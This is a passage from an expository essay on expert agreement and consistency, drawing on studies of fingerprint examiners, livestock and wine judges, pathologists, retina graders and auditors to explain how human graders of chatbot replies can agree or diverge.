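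Dror's experiment compared examiners with their own past decisions, so it didn't directly measure whether they agreed more with each other. An example shows how they could. Suppose ten examiners compare two ambiguous prints, and six call them a match. Two of the examiners picked at random have a 47% chance of agreeing. If all ten hear that the suspect has confessed and three of the other four change their minds, the chance rises to 80%, although nobody has found anything new in the prints. Even if most confessions are true, a court that hears about both the confession and the match will count the confession twice.

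A survey of forensic pathologists did find that agreement rose when they knew the history of each case. In December 2016, Oliver, funded by the US Department of Justice, gave pathologists these histories and asked them to diagnose injuries from photographs of skin. The median consensus on a question was about 98%. It had been about 80% without the histories. This result is harder to interpret than that of the fingerprint experiment, because a patient's history is often a legitimate part of a diagnosis. Knowing how an injury happened could have helped the pathologists identify it, or it could have led them all to the expected answer. To find out which, researchers would have to give some pathologists a false history and see whether they agreed on the wrong diagnosis.

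For the same reason, graders are likely to agree more when they know which company's model wrote a reply or can see each other's scores, but this increase is not a sign that they have become more accurate.

### When dissent is a good sign

If close agreement can come from copying, some disagreement may be reassuring. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that laypeople often have more reason to believe a theory when a few experts reject it than when all of them accept it. One of his examples is N-rays, a form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot claimed to have discovered in the early twentieth century. Several other French physicists then reported observing N-rays, presumably because Blondlot was eminent, and many of their colleagues came to accept the mistaken theory.

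Dellsén illustrates his argument with 100 experts, at least 51 of whom accept a theory. A layperson thinks there is a 1% chance that nearly all the others have simply gone along with the majority. Otherwise, each of the remaining 49 has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. All 49 would then accept a true theory only about 0.6% of the time, whereas there would be exactly five holdouts about 18% of the time. Unanimity among independent experts is so unlikely that, when it occurs, the layperson has to take seriously the possibility that the others followed the majority. In Dellsén's calculation, support for the theory is greatest when 95 of the 100 experts accept it. Acceptance by all 100 still supports the theory, but only about as much as acceptance by 86.

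The result depends on the layperson's starting probabilities, and Dellsén does not claim that it always holds. It doesn't apply where experts are very unlikely to be wrong. For example, nobody should become more confident that the Earth is round because a few geologists deny it.

Experts' agreement on one question can also be better evidence that they are right if they disagree about other questions. In *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, Dellsén considers experts who agree on one theory but argue about others in the same field. Experts who accept theories too easily would probably have agreed about the others too, so the disagreement is some evidence that these experts have good grounds for the theory they accept. He mentions a panel of geneticists that reported on the dangers of atomic radiation in 1956 and concealed how much its members disagreed about related questions,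 apparently for fear of losing its authority. In Dellsén's view, admitting those disagreements could have given the public more reason to trust the conclusions the panel shared.

The same reasoning applies to grading if the items have correct scores. If three graders agree about most replies but disagree about a few difficult ones, their disagreements suggest that they are not just copying each other or applying an easy rule, such as giving every long reply a 4.

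But copying is only one source of shared error. In the formal version of his argument, Dellsén treats as negligible the chance that independent experts will nearly all accept a false theory. Koriat's participants had no contact with one another, and about three-quarters of their answers on the misleading lines were still wrong. The other quarter were right, so anyone could have correctly taken the dissent as a sign of independent thinking and still been wrong about the lines by trusting the majority.

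## How much do specialists agree in different fields?

In figures that Shanteau collected from separate studies of working professionals, agreement was highest among weather forecasters, who agreed almost perfectly, and lowest among stockbrokers, who barely agreed at all. For each field, he gave one correlation for how consistent professionals were with themselves and another for how much they agreed with one another. Having both helps explain disagreement, since two graders can differ either because each is inconsistent or because they consistently weigh the criteria differently.

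The studies covered very different kinds of judgment. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, 1997) covers forecasts of temperature and precipitation. Kida (1980) asked auditors to judge from financial ratios whether companies were likely to stay in business. Trumbo and colleagues (1962) had licensed inspectors grade wheat samples. Goldberg and Werts (1966) asked clinical psychologists to assess patients from test results and other records, and Slovic (1969) studied how stockbrokers rate shares. The figures for livestock judges come from Phelps and Shanteau (1978), and the pathologists are the three in Einhorn's study.

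| Field | Original study | Self-consistency | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Stewart and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Livestock judges | Phelps and Shanteau | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Auditors | Kida | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Grain inspectors | Trumbo and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Pathologists | Einhorn | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Clinical psychologists | Goldberg and Werts | 0.44 | 0.40 or less |
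| Stockbrokers | Slovic | 0.40 or less | 0.32 |

Feldon observes in the encyclopedia article *Expertise* that agreement in a field is closely related to self-consistency. The two columns correlate at 0.76 across these seven fields, taking the "or less" figures at their upper limit. Without the livestock judges, the correlation would be 0.97.

### Erratic graders and divided graders

Some link between the columns is inevitable, because inconsistency limits agreement. Suppose two inspectors apply exactly the same standard, but each one's repeated grades correlate at only 0.62. Their grades will then correlate with each other at about 0.62 as well, because they differ only by the same random variation found in one inspector's repeated grades. Dividing a field's agreement by its self-consistency, which statisticians call a correction for attenuation, therefore gives a rough estimate of how well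 its specialists would agree if each were perfectly consistent.

The estimate for the grain inspectors is 0.60/0.62, or 0.97, the same as for the weather forecasters. On these figures, the inspectors hardly differed in their standards, and nearly all their disagreement came from grading the same wheat differently on different occasions. The estimate is 0.91 for the clinical psychologists, 0.84 for the auditors, 0.80 for the stockbrokers and only 0.52 for the livestock judges.

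Grain inspectors and livestock judges have similarly low agreement, but for different reasons, so averaging repeated grades would help the inspectors and do little for the judges. If each inspector graded every sample four times and averaged the results, agreement between two inspectors would rise from 0.60 to about 0.84, assuming their errors were independent each time. The same procedure would raise agreement between two livestock judges from 0.50 to 0.52.

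Even if the inspectors agreed more, their grades would not necessarily be more accurate. Wheat has official grading standards, so Trumbo and colleagues could also check the inspectors' accuracy. The inspectors misgraded nearly a third of the samples, and when they graded samples a second time, they changed more than a third of the grades. More experienced inspectors were more confident but no more accurate.

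Taken at face value, the pathologists' agreement of 0.55 and self-consistency of 0.50 would mean that they matched their colleagues better than they matched themselves, and the correction would give an impossible correlation of 1.10. The gap may be due to chance, since there were only three pathologists, or the slides they saw twice may have been harder to rate than the rest. Either way, small differences between rows mean little.

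### The livestock judges

Livestock judges rank breeding animals at shows, and their rankings affect what the animals are worth. In *Livestock Judges* (1978), Phelps and Shanteau asked experienced judges to rate the breeding quality of gilts (young female pigs), mainly to find out how much information an expert can use. Earlier research on other professions had suggested that experts use only a few cues, however many are available.

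The judges first rated gilts from written descriptions of 11 characteristics, such as weight and length. Phelps and Shanteau had varied these characteristics independently, so that a heavy gilt was no more likely than a light one to be long. This let them test statistically which characteristics changed each judge's ratings. The judges used between 9 and 11 of them, far more than earlier research had suggested.

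The judges then rated gilts from photographs, and the same kind of analysis found that they were using fewer than three characteristics. Their skill had presumably not changed. The analysis underestimated how much they were taking in, because characteristics are correlated in real animals. When a judge prefers a pig that is both heavier and longer, an analyst can't tell which feature influenced him.

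The judges were clearly skilled, if skill is measured by self-consistency. The correlation between a judge's first and second ratings of the same pigs was 0.96, so the first ratings accounted for about 92% of the variation in the second. The correlation between different judges' ratings was 0.50, so one judge's ratings accounted for only 25% of the variation in another's. Few of these differences can have been slips, because a judge who slipped often could not have repeated his own ratings so closely. The judges disagreed because each had a different and definite view of what made a good gilt.

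The swine judges' correlation of 0.50 was only slightly higher than that of the two invented graders who weighed accuracy and clarity in opposite ways. The invented graders' scores correlated at 0.47 when the two features were unrelated, and would have correlated at about 0.45 if each grader had been only as self-consistent as a livestock judge. The swine judges' priorities may therefore have differed greatly, though with 11 characteristics to weigh, there are many other ways to arrive at 0.50.

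The judges might have agreed more about pigs in a show ring, where good features tend to occur together. When written descriptions vary every characteristic independently, they include many unusual animals, such as very heavy gilts with poor muscling. Shanteau's table has a single agreement figure for the study, which doesn't separate the written descriptions from the photographs.

A pig farmer who sells lean meat and one who needs sows that raise large litters might rank the same gilts differently, and both could be right for their own herds. That would be a difference of criteria, like the one between the psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies. But the figures fit equally well with some of the judges being wrong. A judge who has always overvalued long backs will repeat his ratings as consistently as one who has learned what makes a good sow. Researchers could find out which explanation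 is right by following the gilts and recording how their litters did.

Adding more judges would hide their disagreement. If individual judges' ratings correlate at 0.50, the formula for pooled ratings gives the average of ten judges a reliability of 0.91. A second panel of ten would produce almost the same ranking, so someone who saw only the panels' results would think that swine judges agree closely. The average might still be a compromise that suited neither the meat producer nor the breeder.

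### The wine judges

Wine judges do badly on both measures. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested judges during their ordinary work at a California competition. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines containing hidden sets of three glasses poured from the same bottle. Hodgson ran the test every year from 2005 to 2008, with 65 to 70 judges each time.

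Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave a bronze to one glass and a gold to another from the same bottle. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, although the competition is meant to pick out the best. Hodgson also analysed each panel's scores as a whole and found that only about half of the panels gave awards that depended solely on the wine.

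Grouping scores into medals makes judges look somewhat more erratic than they are. If a wine is on the border between silver and gold, a one-point change in score can change its medal, while a larger change within a band does not. This could explain why so few judges stayed within one medal group. It can't explain a judge who moves a wine from bronze to gold, because those scores are at least the whole silver band apart.

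In *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson suggested that a wine judge should reach a weighted kappa of 0.7 with his own repeated scores to count as an expert. Fewer than 30% of the judges in his own study would have qualified, and the same was true in a separate study by Gawel and Godden. The threshold is a matter of choice, and more judges would meet a lower one. Still, most of these people were already judging wine as experts, so a failure rate above 70% raises serious doubts about how competitions recruit judges.

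The wine critic Tim Atkin thought it unremarkable that some judges are better than others, and objected that newspapers had exaggerated the results into a claim that trained palates are terrible at judging wine. He pointed out that Hodgson's work was restricted to California, and that readers couldn't tell whether the judges who did badly were seasoned show judges or sommeliers with a few weeks' experience. Gawel and Godden studied Australian tasters, which partly answers the complaint about California. Atkin's point about who the judges were is stronger. Hodgson treated people as experts if a competition had accepted them as judges. Such acceptance is a form of reputation, and reputation was a poor guide to accuracy in Burgman and colleagues' workshops.

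Other tasters have done better. UC Davis summarised a study in which most judges scored wines consistently while giving different wines widely different scores. The spread matters because a judge who gives every wine 15 out of 20 is consistent but useless. About 64% of the judges told red wines apart better than white wines. The researchers suspected that they were using colour as a cue, since deeply coloured reds also tend to have more flavour. If so, part of the judges' consistency came from looking at the wine, and they could all have underrated an excellent but pale red.

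Tasters who are individually consistent can still disagree with each other, and the evidence for their agreement is no stronger than the evidence for their consistency. *The preferences and prejudices of Australian wine critics* compared the scores that four critics gave to the same 258 wines. On average, two critics' scores correlated at 0.435. The ICC was 0.426, and the study also reports an alpha of 0.748. The alpha is much higher because it is Cronbach's alpha, not Krippendorff's, and describes the critics' combined score. Applying the formula for an average of four graders to the ICC of 0.426 gives 0.748.

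Panels of judges also disagree with each other. In another 2009 paper, Hodgson compared results from 13 American wine competitions. Of the 2,440 wines that had entered more than three of them, 47% won a gold medal somewhere, but 84% of those gold-medal wines received no award in at least one other competition. Some mixed results are to be expected when a wine enters many competitions, but Hodgson also found that winning gold in one did not affect a wine's chance of winning gold in another. Averaging the scores of a few judges was evidently not enough to make the medals reliable.

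*Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) reviewed the studies of wine judging and compared them with research on six other fields: medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. On average, wine judges were less consistent with themselves and agreed less with each other than professionals in the other fields. Ashton regards both consistency and agreement as necessary for expertise in wine judging, so he sides with Einhorn against Shanteau. If Shanteau is right that experts need not agree, critics with different tastes may each be expert. The inconsistent scores that Hodgson's judges gave to repeated pours of the same wine are harder to reconcile with expertise, since even Shanteau required experts to treat like cases alike.

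### How far to trust the ranking

Later reviews have done more to explain the differences between fields than to change their ranking. In *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, Thomas and Lawrence (2018) explain why professionals are more skilled in some fields than in others by pointing to features of the work, such as whether outcomes can be measured and whether practitioners receive useful feedback. Thomas had earlier worked with Shanteau, and the review builds on the same idea that competence depends on the task. But it covers skill more broadly, and a profession could become more skilled without ranking higher on agreement. Ashton's review adds wine judging near the bottom of the ranking and gives no reason to think that weather forecasters no longer rank at the top.

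The order in the middle of the table is much less secure, because the correlations depend on how much the items differ. Suppose two auditors' ratings correlate at 0.76 for companies that range from thriving to nearly bankrupt. If the companies had differed half as much in quality and the auditors had made errors of the same size, the correlation would have been 0.44. Livestock judges who correlate at 0.50 on a set of broadly similar gilts would correlate at 0.80 on a set that varied twice as much, again with errors of the same size. Auditors and livestock judges could therefore swap places in the table because the items changed, even if their judgment did not.

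Even within a profession, agreement depends on the task. Two other studies of auditors found average correlations of 0.70 for judgments of companies' internal controls and 0.68 for decisions about how far to rely on those controls. These are close to Kida's 0.76, so the auditors' place in the table is one of the more secure. In medicine, by contrast, the pathologists in the breast biopsy study did far better on invasive cancer than on atypia, so a single row for "pathologists" can't represent both results.

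Most of the studies were also small. Three pathologists provide only three pairs, so one unusual doctor affects two of the three correlations behind the average. Slovic's paper was, according to its subtitle, a study of "a stockbroker's decision processes", so it can't support conclusions about a whole industry. The measures of self-consistency differ too. Some researchers repeat items within a single session and others wait days or months, so a field can look more consistent because its researchers repeated the items sooner.

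Researchers have disagreed about whether the professionals at the bottom of the table are experts. As Feldon explains, Shanteau thought that specialists in an underdeveloped science could still be experts. They may apply the best available knowledge well, but they have to fill its gaps with personal judgment, which varies from person to person. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that expertise can exist only where training and experience make people more reliable and more successful. In his 1994 book *House of Cards*, he concluded that clinical psychology didn't meet that standard.

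Most of the studies behind the table tested only professionals, so the agreement of 0.40 among psychologists can't settle that dispute. High agreement is also hard to interpret without novices for comparison. Forecasters may agree at 0.95 about tomorrow's temperature because they have learned a great deal, or because the weather maps make the answer plain to anyone who can read them.

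## Do specialists agree more than novices on the same task?

Specialists usually agree more than novices when both groups judge the same items, but the difference is often small, and in some tasks researchers have found none. The steadiest rise in agreement comes from auditing. In 1987, Ettenson, Shanteau and Krogstad gave the same cases to 11 accounting students, 10 audit seniors (who are a few years into the job) and 10 partners (who run the firm), using rank as the measure of expertise. Participants judged materiality, which is whether an item in a company's accounts is large enough to matter to people who rely on them. The average correlation was 0.66 between two students, 0.76 between two seniors and 0.83 between two partners.

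Partners may agree more because they have learned a common standard that students haven't yet picked up. Or all three groups may have much the same standard, and partners may apply it more consistently. Suppose that the judgments of any two people in the same group would correlate at 0.9 if each person were perfectly consistent. If a student's first and second judgments of the same cases correlated at 0.73, and a partner's at 0.92, then two students' judgments would correlate at 0.66 and two partners' at 0.83. Greater self-consistency would explain the whole rise. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* gives some support for this explanation. It reanalysed an earlier study of auditors and found that the CWS index, which depends partly on self-consistency, detected the differences in expertise between the groups.

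The groups were also small enough for one person to change the average substantially. Eleven students make 55 pairs, and each student belongs to 10 of them. If ten students had agreed with one another as well as the seniors did, at 0.76, and the eleventh had correlated with them at only 0.21, the students' average would still have been 0.66. One senior who correlated with the others at 0.48 could also account for the whole gap between seniors and partners. Shanteau said that other studies of auditors had generally found similar trends, which makes a single unusual student a less likely explanation.

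Auditors can also come to agree by learning what their manager wants. Meixner and Welker found in 1988 that staff auditors agreed more the longer they had worked under the same manager, but that time at the firm made no such difference. If experience brought auditors closer to the right answer, years at the firm should have increased agreement too. The same pattern would appear whether the staff learned sound judgment from their manager or picked up the manager's errors.

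Accuracy is hard to check in auditing. *Experience Effects in Auditing* (Bonner, 1990) described the results of earlier research on experience as mixed and noted that many audit tasks have no objective measure of performance. Even when accuracy can be measured, auditors don't always do well. *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks* (Davis and colleagues, 2000) studied estimates of how often errors occur, a task on which auditors were already known to have only low to moderate accuracy. So the partners' 0.83 shows that they judge materiality alike, but their judgments could still be inaccurate.

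### Estimates with a known outcome

Spence and Brucks (1997), in *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments*, measured both agreement and accuracy. A growing body of research had suggested that experts' decisions were little better than novices', if they were better at all. Spence and Brucks argued that the difference depends on how much structure a problem has to begin with. A novice can follow steps that are all laid out, as in a tax form with instructions, while an expert has little to apply when there are hardly any steps to follow. They therefore predicted that experts would have the largest advantage on moderately structured problems.

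In Spence and Brucks's experiment, the experts' judgments were more accurate and more tightly clustered than the novices'. Einhorn would have expected this, since accurate estimates of the same figure can't be far apart. Spence and Brucks could check the judgments for accuracy, so they could tell that the experts hadn't clustered around a wrong figure.

But experts can be more accurate than novices and still overestimate their own accuracy. In *Problem-problem solver characteristics affecting the calibration of judgments*, Spence (1996) asked experts and novices for a best estimate and a range around it. The experts' best estimates were more accurate, but their ranges were narrower and contained the actual outcome less often than the novices' ranges did. Suppose a house sells for $300,000. An appraiser who values it at $310,000, and is sure it will sell for between $305,000 and $315,000,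 has made a better estimate than a student who guesses $340,000, give or take $60,000, but only the student's range includes the price.

An evaluator who asked a panel of such experts for scores and confidence ranges would find that the scores agreed closely and the ranges were narrow. She would be right to prefer their scores to the novices', but not to assume that the scores were as accurate as the ranges implied.

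### Breast biopsies

Medical studies are larger, but they tend to compare specialists with other doctors, so they have no real novices. They also tend to measure how often each doctor agrees with an expert panel, and seldom report how often doctors in the same group agree with one another.

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 practising pathologists, excluding trainees, each diagnose 60 slides from a set of 240. Three internationally recognised breast pathologists set the reference diagnoses by first diagnosing all 240 slides separately and then discussing those they had disagreed on. The practising pathologists matched the reference diagnosis on only 48% of atypia cases.

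Pathologists who saw more breast cases in their ordinary work matched the panel more often:

| Breast cases per week | Pathologists | Diagnoses that matched the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 31 | 72% |
| 5 to 9 | 44 | 75% |
| 10 to 19 | 31 | 78% |
| 20 or more | 9 | 80% |

The trend was statistically significant (P = 0.001), and caseload still mattered after Elmore and colleagues adjusted for practice size and academic affiliation. They describe the effect as small. The top and bottom rows differ by about five slides out of 60. Reputation and training mattered about as much. The 27 pathologists who had completed a fellowship in breast pathology, or who said their colleagues considered them experts in it, matched the panel on 79% of slides, compared with 74% for everyone else. This difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.055).

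We can use Lehner's formula to estimate agreement between pathologists from the caseload figures, if we assume that errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong diagnoses possible for each slide. Two pathologists who each match the panel 72% of the time would then agree with each other on 54% of slides, and two who each match it 80% of the time would agree on 65%. These figures are rough because pathologists are likely to make the same mistakes on the same difficult slides.

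How often participants match the panel can be quite different from how often they match each other. Elmore and colleagues use as an illustration a slide that the panel diagnosed as atypia. Of 27 participants, 13 also diagnosed atypia, 9 called it benign and 5 diagnosed ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. So 48% matched the panel, but two participants picked at random would have agreed only 35% of the time.

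Before their discussions, all three panel members gave the same diagnosis on 180 of the 240 slides. On each of the other 60, at most one of the three possible pairs can have agreed. Two panel members therefore agreed, on average, on between 75% and 83% of slides, which is at most eight points above the 75% on which the participating pathologists matched the reference diagnosis. The panel members' initial diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis on 90% of slides, but that is a less fair comparison because they helped to decide the reference diagnosis and the participants didn't.

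The experts' advantage looks larger on atypia. The panel's first diagnoses imply that two members agreed on at least 60% of the slides they eventually called atypia, whereas participants agreed 35% of the time on the slide just described. One slide is weak evidence, but participants' low rate of matching on atypia overall suggests the same.

These results don't show that the busier pathologists were more often correct. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. The panel members were known for teaching as well as research, and pathologists who see many breast cases may have learned the conventions such people teach. Academic pathologists also matched the panel more often than those with no academic affiliation. Still, the results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the panel's verdict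 with the participants' most common diagnosis on 17 slides where the two differed. Most participants seem to have shared whatever conventions the panel had on most slides.

In a smaller comparison, *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology*, general pathologists agreed well with the specialist on high-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, moderately on lower grades, and poorly on columnar cell lesions without atypia (a change in the shape of the cells lining the breast's lobules). Because the study included only one specialist, its results can't show whether disagreements reflect specialist expertise or that person's habits.

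### Retinal images

Specialists and generalists differed even less when they graded photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three ophthalmologists with further training in the retina and three general ophthalmologists grade the same images on a five-step scale, from no disease to the most advanced stage. The three retina specialists also set the reference grades, discussing every image they had disagreed on until they reached agreement. Of the images, 1,813 were clear enough to grade.

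| Grader | Weighted kappa with the reference | Cases of moderate or worse disease detected |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialist A | 0.82 | 74.6% |
| Retina specialist B | 0.80 | 74.4% |
| Retina specialist C | 0.91 | 82.1% |
| Ophthalmologist A | 0.84 | 75.2% |
| Ophthalmologist B | 0.80 | 74.9% |
| Ophthalmologist C | 0.82 | 76.4% |

Only specialist C stands out. Specialists A and B did no better than the ophthalmologists, even though they helped set the reference grades. Specialist C may have been the best grader of the six or the most persuasive in the discussions, but we can't tell which from these figures.

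The specialists' majority verdict agreed with the reference more closely than the ophthalmologists' did, with a kappa of 0.91 compared with 0.87. The many healthy eyes in the set, which are easy to agree about, raised both figures. On the 335 images that the reference graded as mild disease or worse, the specialists' majority matched the exact grade 69% of the time and the ophthalmologists' 56%. The specialists' advantage was concentrated in the mild and moderate cases. On the 50 severe cases, the ophthalmologists' majority matched the reference 41 times and the specialists' 36.

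The study also contains a clear case of shared error among specialists, if we accept the final reference grades. On 80 images with mild or moderate disease, at least two of the three specialists initially saw no disease. Using their majority vote as the answer key would have labeled all 80 images healthy. The majority of general ophthalmologists missed 87.

The specialists' extra training also gave them a new source of disagreement. Krause and colleagues also asked for grades of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The study's protocol counted fatty deposits as grounds for referral if they were within one disc diameter (the width of the optic nerve head) of the centre, but some of the retina specialists deliberately used a limit of two. The researchers had to exclude the specialists' independent grades for this condition from the analysis.

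On the main scale, too, the specialists began with different ideas about the boundaries between grades. Many of their disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions, and all three said afterwards that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in the clinic. They therefore disagreed at first partly because they were using different criteria, as the psychiatrists had.

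### Agreement within groups and between them

Specialists and novices can each agree among themselves and still reward different things. Suppose specialists grade chatbot replies with 80% of the weight on accuracy and 20% on clear writing, and novices do the reverse. Suppose also that accuracy and clarity are uncorrelated, and that everyone applies their weights with a consistency of 0.9. By the lens model formula, two specialists' grades will correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so will two novices' grades. A specialist's grades and a novice's will correlate at only 0.47 × 0.81 = 0.38, where 0.47 is the correlation between the two weightings.

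Someone who measured agreement within each group would find no difference between them and might conclude that the cheaper novices would do just as well. Recruiting more graders wouldn't bring the groups together either. With very large panels, the correlation between the two groups' average scores would be

0.38 / √(0.81 × 0.81) = 0.47 (without rounding the 0.38 first).

Larger panels remove the random part of the disagreement but not the difference in priorities. To compare specialists and novices properly, a researcher therefore needs three figures: agreement among the specialists, among the novices, and between the two groups.

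Research on creative writing comes closest to providing all three. In 2008, Kaufman, Baer and two colleagues had 10 experts and 106 non-experts rate the creativity of 205 poems. The non-experts agreed poorly with one another, and their average ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with the experts'. Noise in the averages can't easily explain this, since correcting for it would raise the correlation to only 0.37 even if each panel's average had a reliability as low as 0.6. The two groups seem to have had different ideas of what makes a poem creative.

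The non-experts' poor agreement would be easy to miss in their pooled ratings. If two non-experts' ratings correlated at only 0.13, the average of 106 non-experts' ratings would still have a reliability of 0.94. For the average of ten experts' ratings to be as reliable, two experts' ratings would need to correlate at 0.61.

Kaufman, Baer and Cole turned to short stories in 2009 and found a correlation of 0.71 between experts' and novices' ratings. Most people read far more prose than poetry, so novices may share more of the experts' standards for stories. We can't say which group was right for either poems or stories, because researchers in this field commonly define creative work as work that suitable experts agree is creative, which makes a novice who disagrees wrong by definition.

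The medical studies have a milder form of the same problem. They score generalists against the specialists' consensus, so if generalists had a coherent standard of their own, they would look inaccurate no matter how well they agreed with each other.

### When training in the field makes little difference

Exam boards have often required markers to be teachers. Royal-Dawson and Baird (2009) tested whether this was necessary for a national English test for 14-year-olds in England. They gave 57 people the usual marker training and had them all mark the work of the same 97 students. The markers were graduates with no teaching experience, trainee teachers, qualified teachers and experienced markers. After comparing the four groups' accuracy, the researchers concluded that markers did not need teaching experience.

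Accuracy here means closeness to reference marks, so the result also limits how much the non-teachers can have disagreed with one another. But all four groups had the same mark scheme and the same training in using it, which may have given graduates much of what only teachers would otherwise have known. So the result doesn't show that graduates could replace teachers in marking essays without a scheme.

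Training made just as little difference in an older study from clinical psychology. In 1959, Lewis Goldberg gave clinical psychologists, trainees and hospital secretaries the results of a test in which patients with known diagnoses had copied geometric figures, and asked them which patients had brain damage. Each group was right about two-thirds of the time, while guessing would have been right half the time. If their errors were independent, two psychologists would have agreed on about 56% of the patients, as would two secretaries. If training had taught the psychologists to rely on the same poor sign, they would have agreed more often without being more accurate.

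So novices can agree with one another as much as specialists do, either because the novices have been given the specialists' standard, as the exam markers were, or because the specialists know little that helps with the task. An evaluator who found as much agreement among her crowd workers as among her psychiatrists would need to know which explanation applied.

### How widely graders spread their scores

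Experts and novices may also use the scale differently, which can create a difference in agreement or hide one. In earlier research, some experts gave more extreme ratings than other people, and some gave more moderate ones. Brauer, Chambres and colleagues (2004), in *The Relationship Between Expertise and Evaluative Extremity*, argued that the direction depends on what the expert's work involves. They studied chess players, people who knew antique furniture, politicians and political journalists. Experts whose work requires an overall verdict gave more extreme evaluations than experts whose work is mainly to explain strengths and weaknesses to others.

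One reason experts might give more moderate ratings is that they notice more. Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment by Patricia Linville in which people rated an essay by an invented law school applicant. Those told to think about six characteristics of the essay rated it less extremely than those told to think about two. A grader who considers more features is more likely to find both good and bad ones.

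Brauer and colleagues did not measure agreement, but their findings have consequences for it. If specialists place their scores 50% farther from the middle of the scale than novices do, real differences and errors both grow by that proportion. The correlation between two specialists will then be the same as between two novices, but the gaps between their scores will be 50% larger. A researcher who counted how often graders came within a point of each other would find that the specialists agreed less.

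Now suppose that specialists see some merit and some fault in every answer, so the average gap between their scores for any two answers is only two-thirds of the novices' gap, while their random errors are the same size as the novices'. If two novices correlate at 0.67, two specialists will correlate at 0.47. The specialists would agree less because they compress their scores. This would make their scores less useful for ranking the answers, but it wouldn't mean that they understand the answers less well.

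### The results by task

| Task | Groups compared | Result | Was accuracy checked independently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing: materiality | 11 students, 10 seniors, 10 partners | Correlation within each group rose from 0.66 to 0.76 to 0.83 | No |
| Estimates of a checkable quantity | Experts and novices | Experts' judgments clustered more tightly | Yes, and experts were more accurate |
| Breast biopsies | 115 pathologists, by weekly caseload | Match with an expert panel rose from 72% to 80% | No, the panel's consensus was the reference |
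| Retinal images | 3 retina specialists, 3 ophthalmologists | Kappa with the reference was 0.80 to 0.91 for specialists and 0.80 to 0.84 for ophthalmologists | No, the specialists set the reference |
| Creativity of poems | 10 experts, 106 non-experts | Non-experts agreed poorly; the groups' averages correlated at 0.22 | No |
| Creativity of short stories | Experts and novices | The groups' ratings correlated at 0.71 | No |
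| School English test | 57 markers from four backgrounds | Teaching experience was not needed for accurate marking | Against reference marks only |
| Brain damage from copied figures | Psychologists, trainees, secretaries | About two-thirds correct in every group; agreement not compared | Yes |

Only the auditing and poetry studies directly compare agreement within each group, and neither task has an answer key. Spence and Brucks found that experts' judgments clustered more tightly, which amounts to greater agreement, and that the experts were also more accurate. The biopsy and retinal studies measure how close graders came to a standard set by specialists, which favours the graders who have the most in common with those specialists.

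The biopsy study has the strongest statistics, with 115 participants and a significant trend, but its busiest group had only nine pathologists, and that group's 80% has a confidence interval from 70% to 87%. Shanteau quoted the auditors' three correlations without a significance test. Krause and colleagues did not test whether the retina specialists differed from the ophthalmologists, and a test would have been of little use with so few graders. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every specialist had outscored every ophthalmologist, a two-sided test comparing the actual split with all the others would have given P = 0.10.

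## Which features of a task make specialists converge?

By the early 1990s, decision researchers had found that experts' judgments were often biased, while cognitive scientists had found that experts surpassed novices in nearly every kind of thinking. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in Experts* that both groups were right about the people they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly tested people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and cognitive scientists had mostly tested people in fields where the material doesn't change, such as physics.

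In Shanteau's theory, competence has five components. Experts need enough knowledge of their field, the psychological traits associated with experts, the cognitive skills to make hard decisions, and suitable strategies for making them. They also need a task with suitable characteristics, which Shanteau thought earlier researchers had neglected. He listed the features that go with good and poor performance:

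| Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|
| The material stays the same | The material changes |
| Decisions are about things | Decisions are about behaviour |
| Experts agree on the stimuli | Experts disagree on the stimuli |
| Problems are more predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Tasks repeat | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
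| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem splits into parts | The problem doesn't split into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The list is about competence, which should bring specialists together only when a question has one right answer.

The third row is circular because it uses agreement to explain agreement. Saying that auditors agree because auditing is a field in which experts agree on the stimuli explains nothing. The row is more useful if "stimuli" means the separate features of an item. Pathologists who agree that a slide contains lacunar cells are more likely to agree on the diagnosis, as Holman and colleagues found for Hodgkin's disease. But a researcher would then have to measure agreement on the features separately from agreement on the verdict. Without separate measurements, it is safer to leave the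 row out when using the list to predict agreement.

### Regularity and feedback

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists with very different views of experts, later reduced the list to a few conditions in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment. As a young man in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but the school's results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. Kahneman and Klein set out to explore their differences and found that they mostly agreed.

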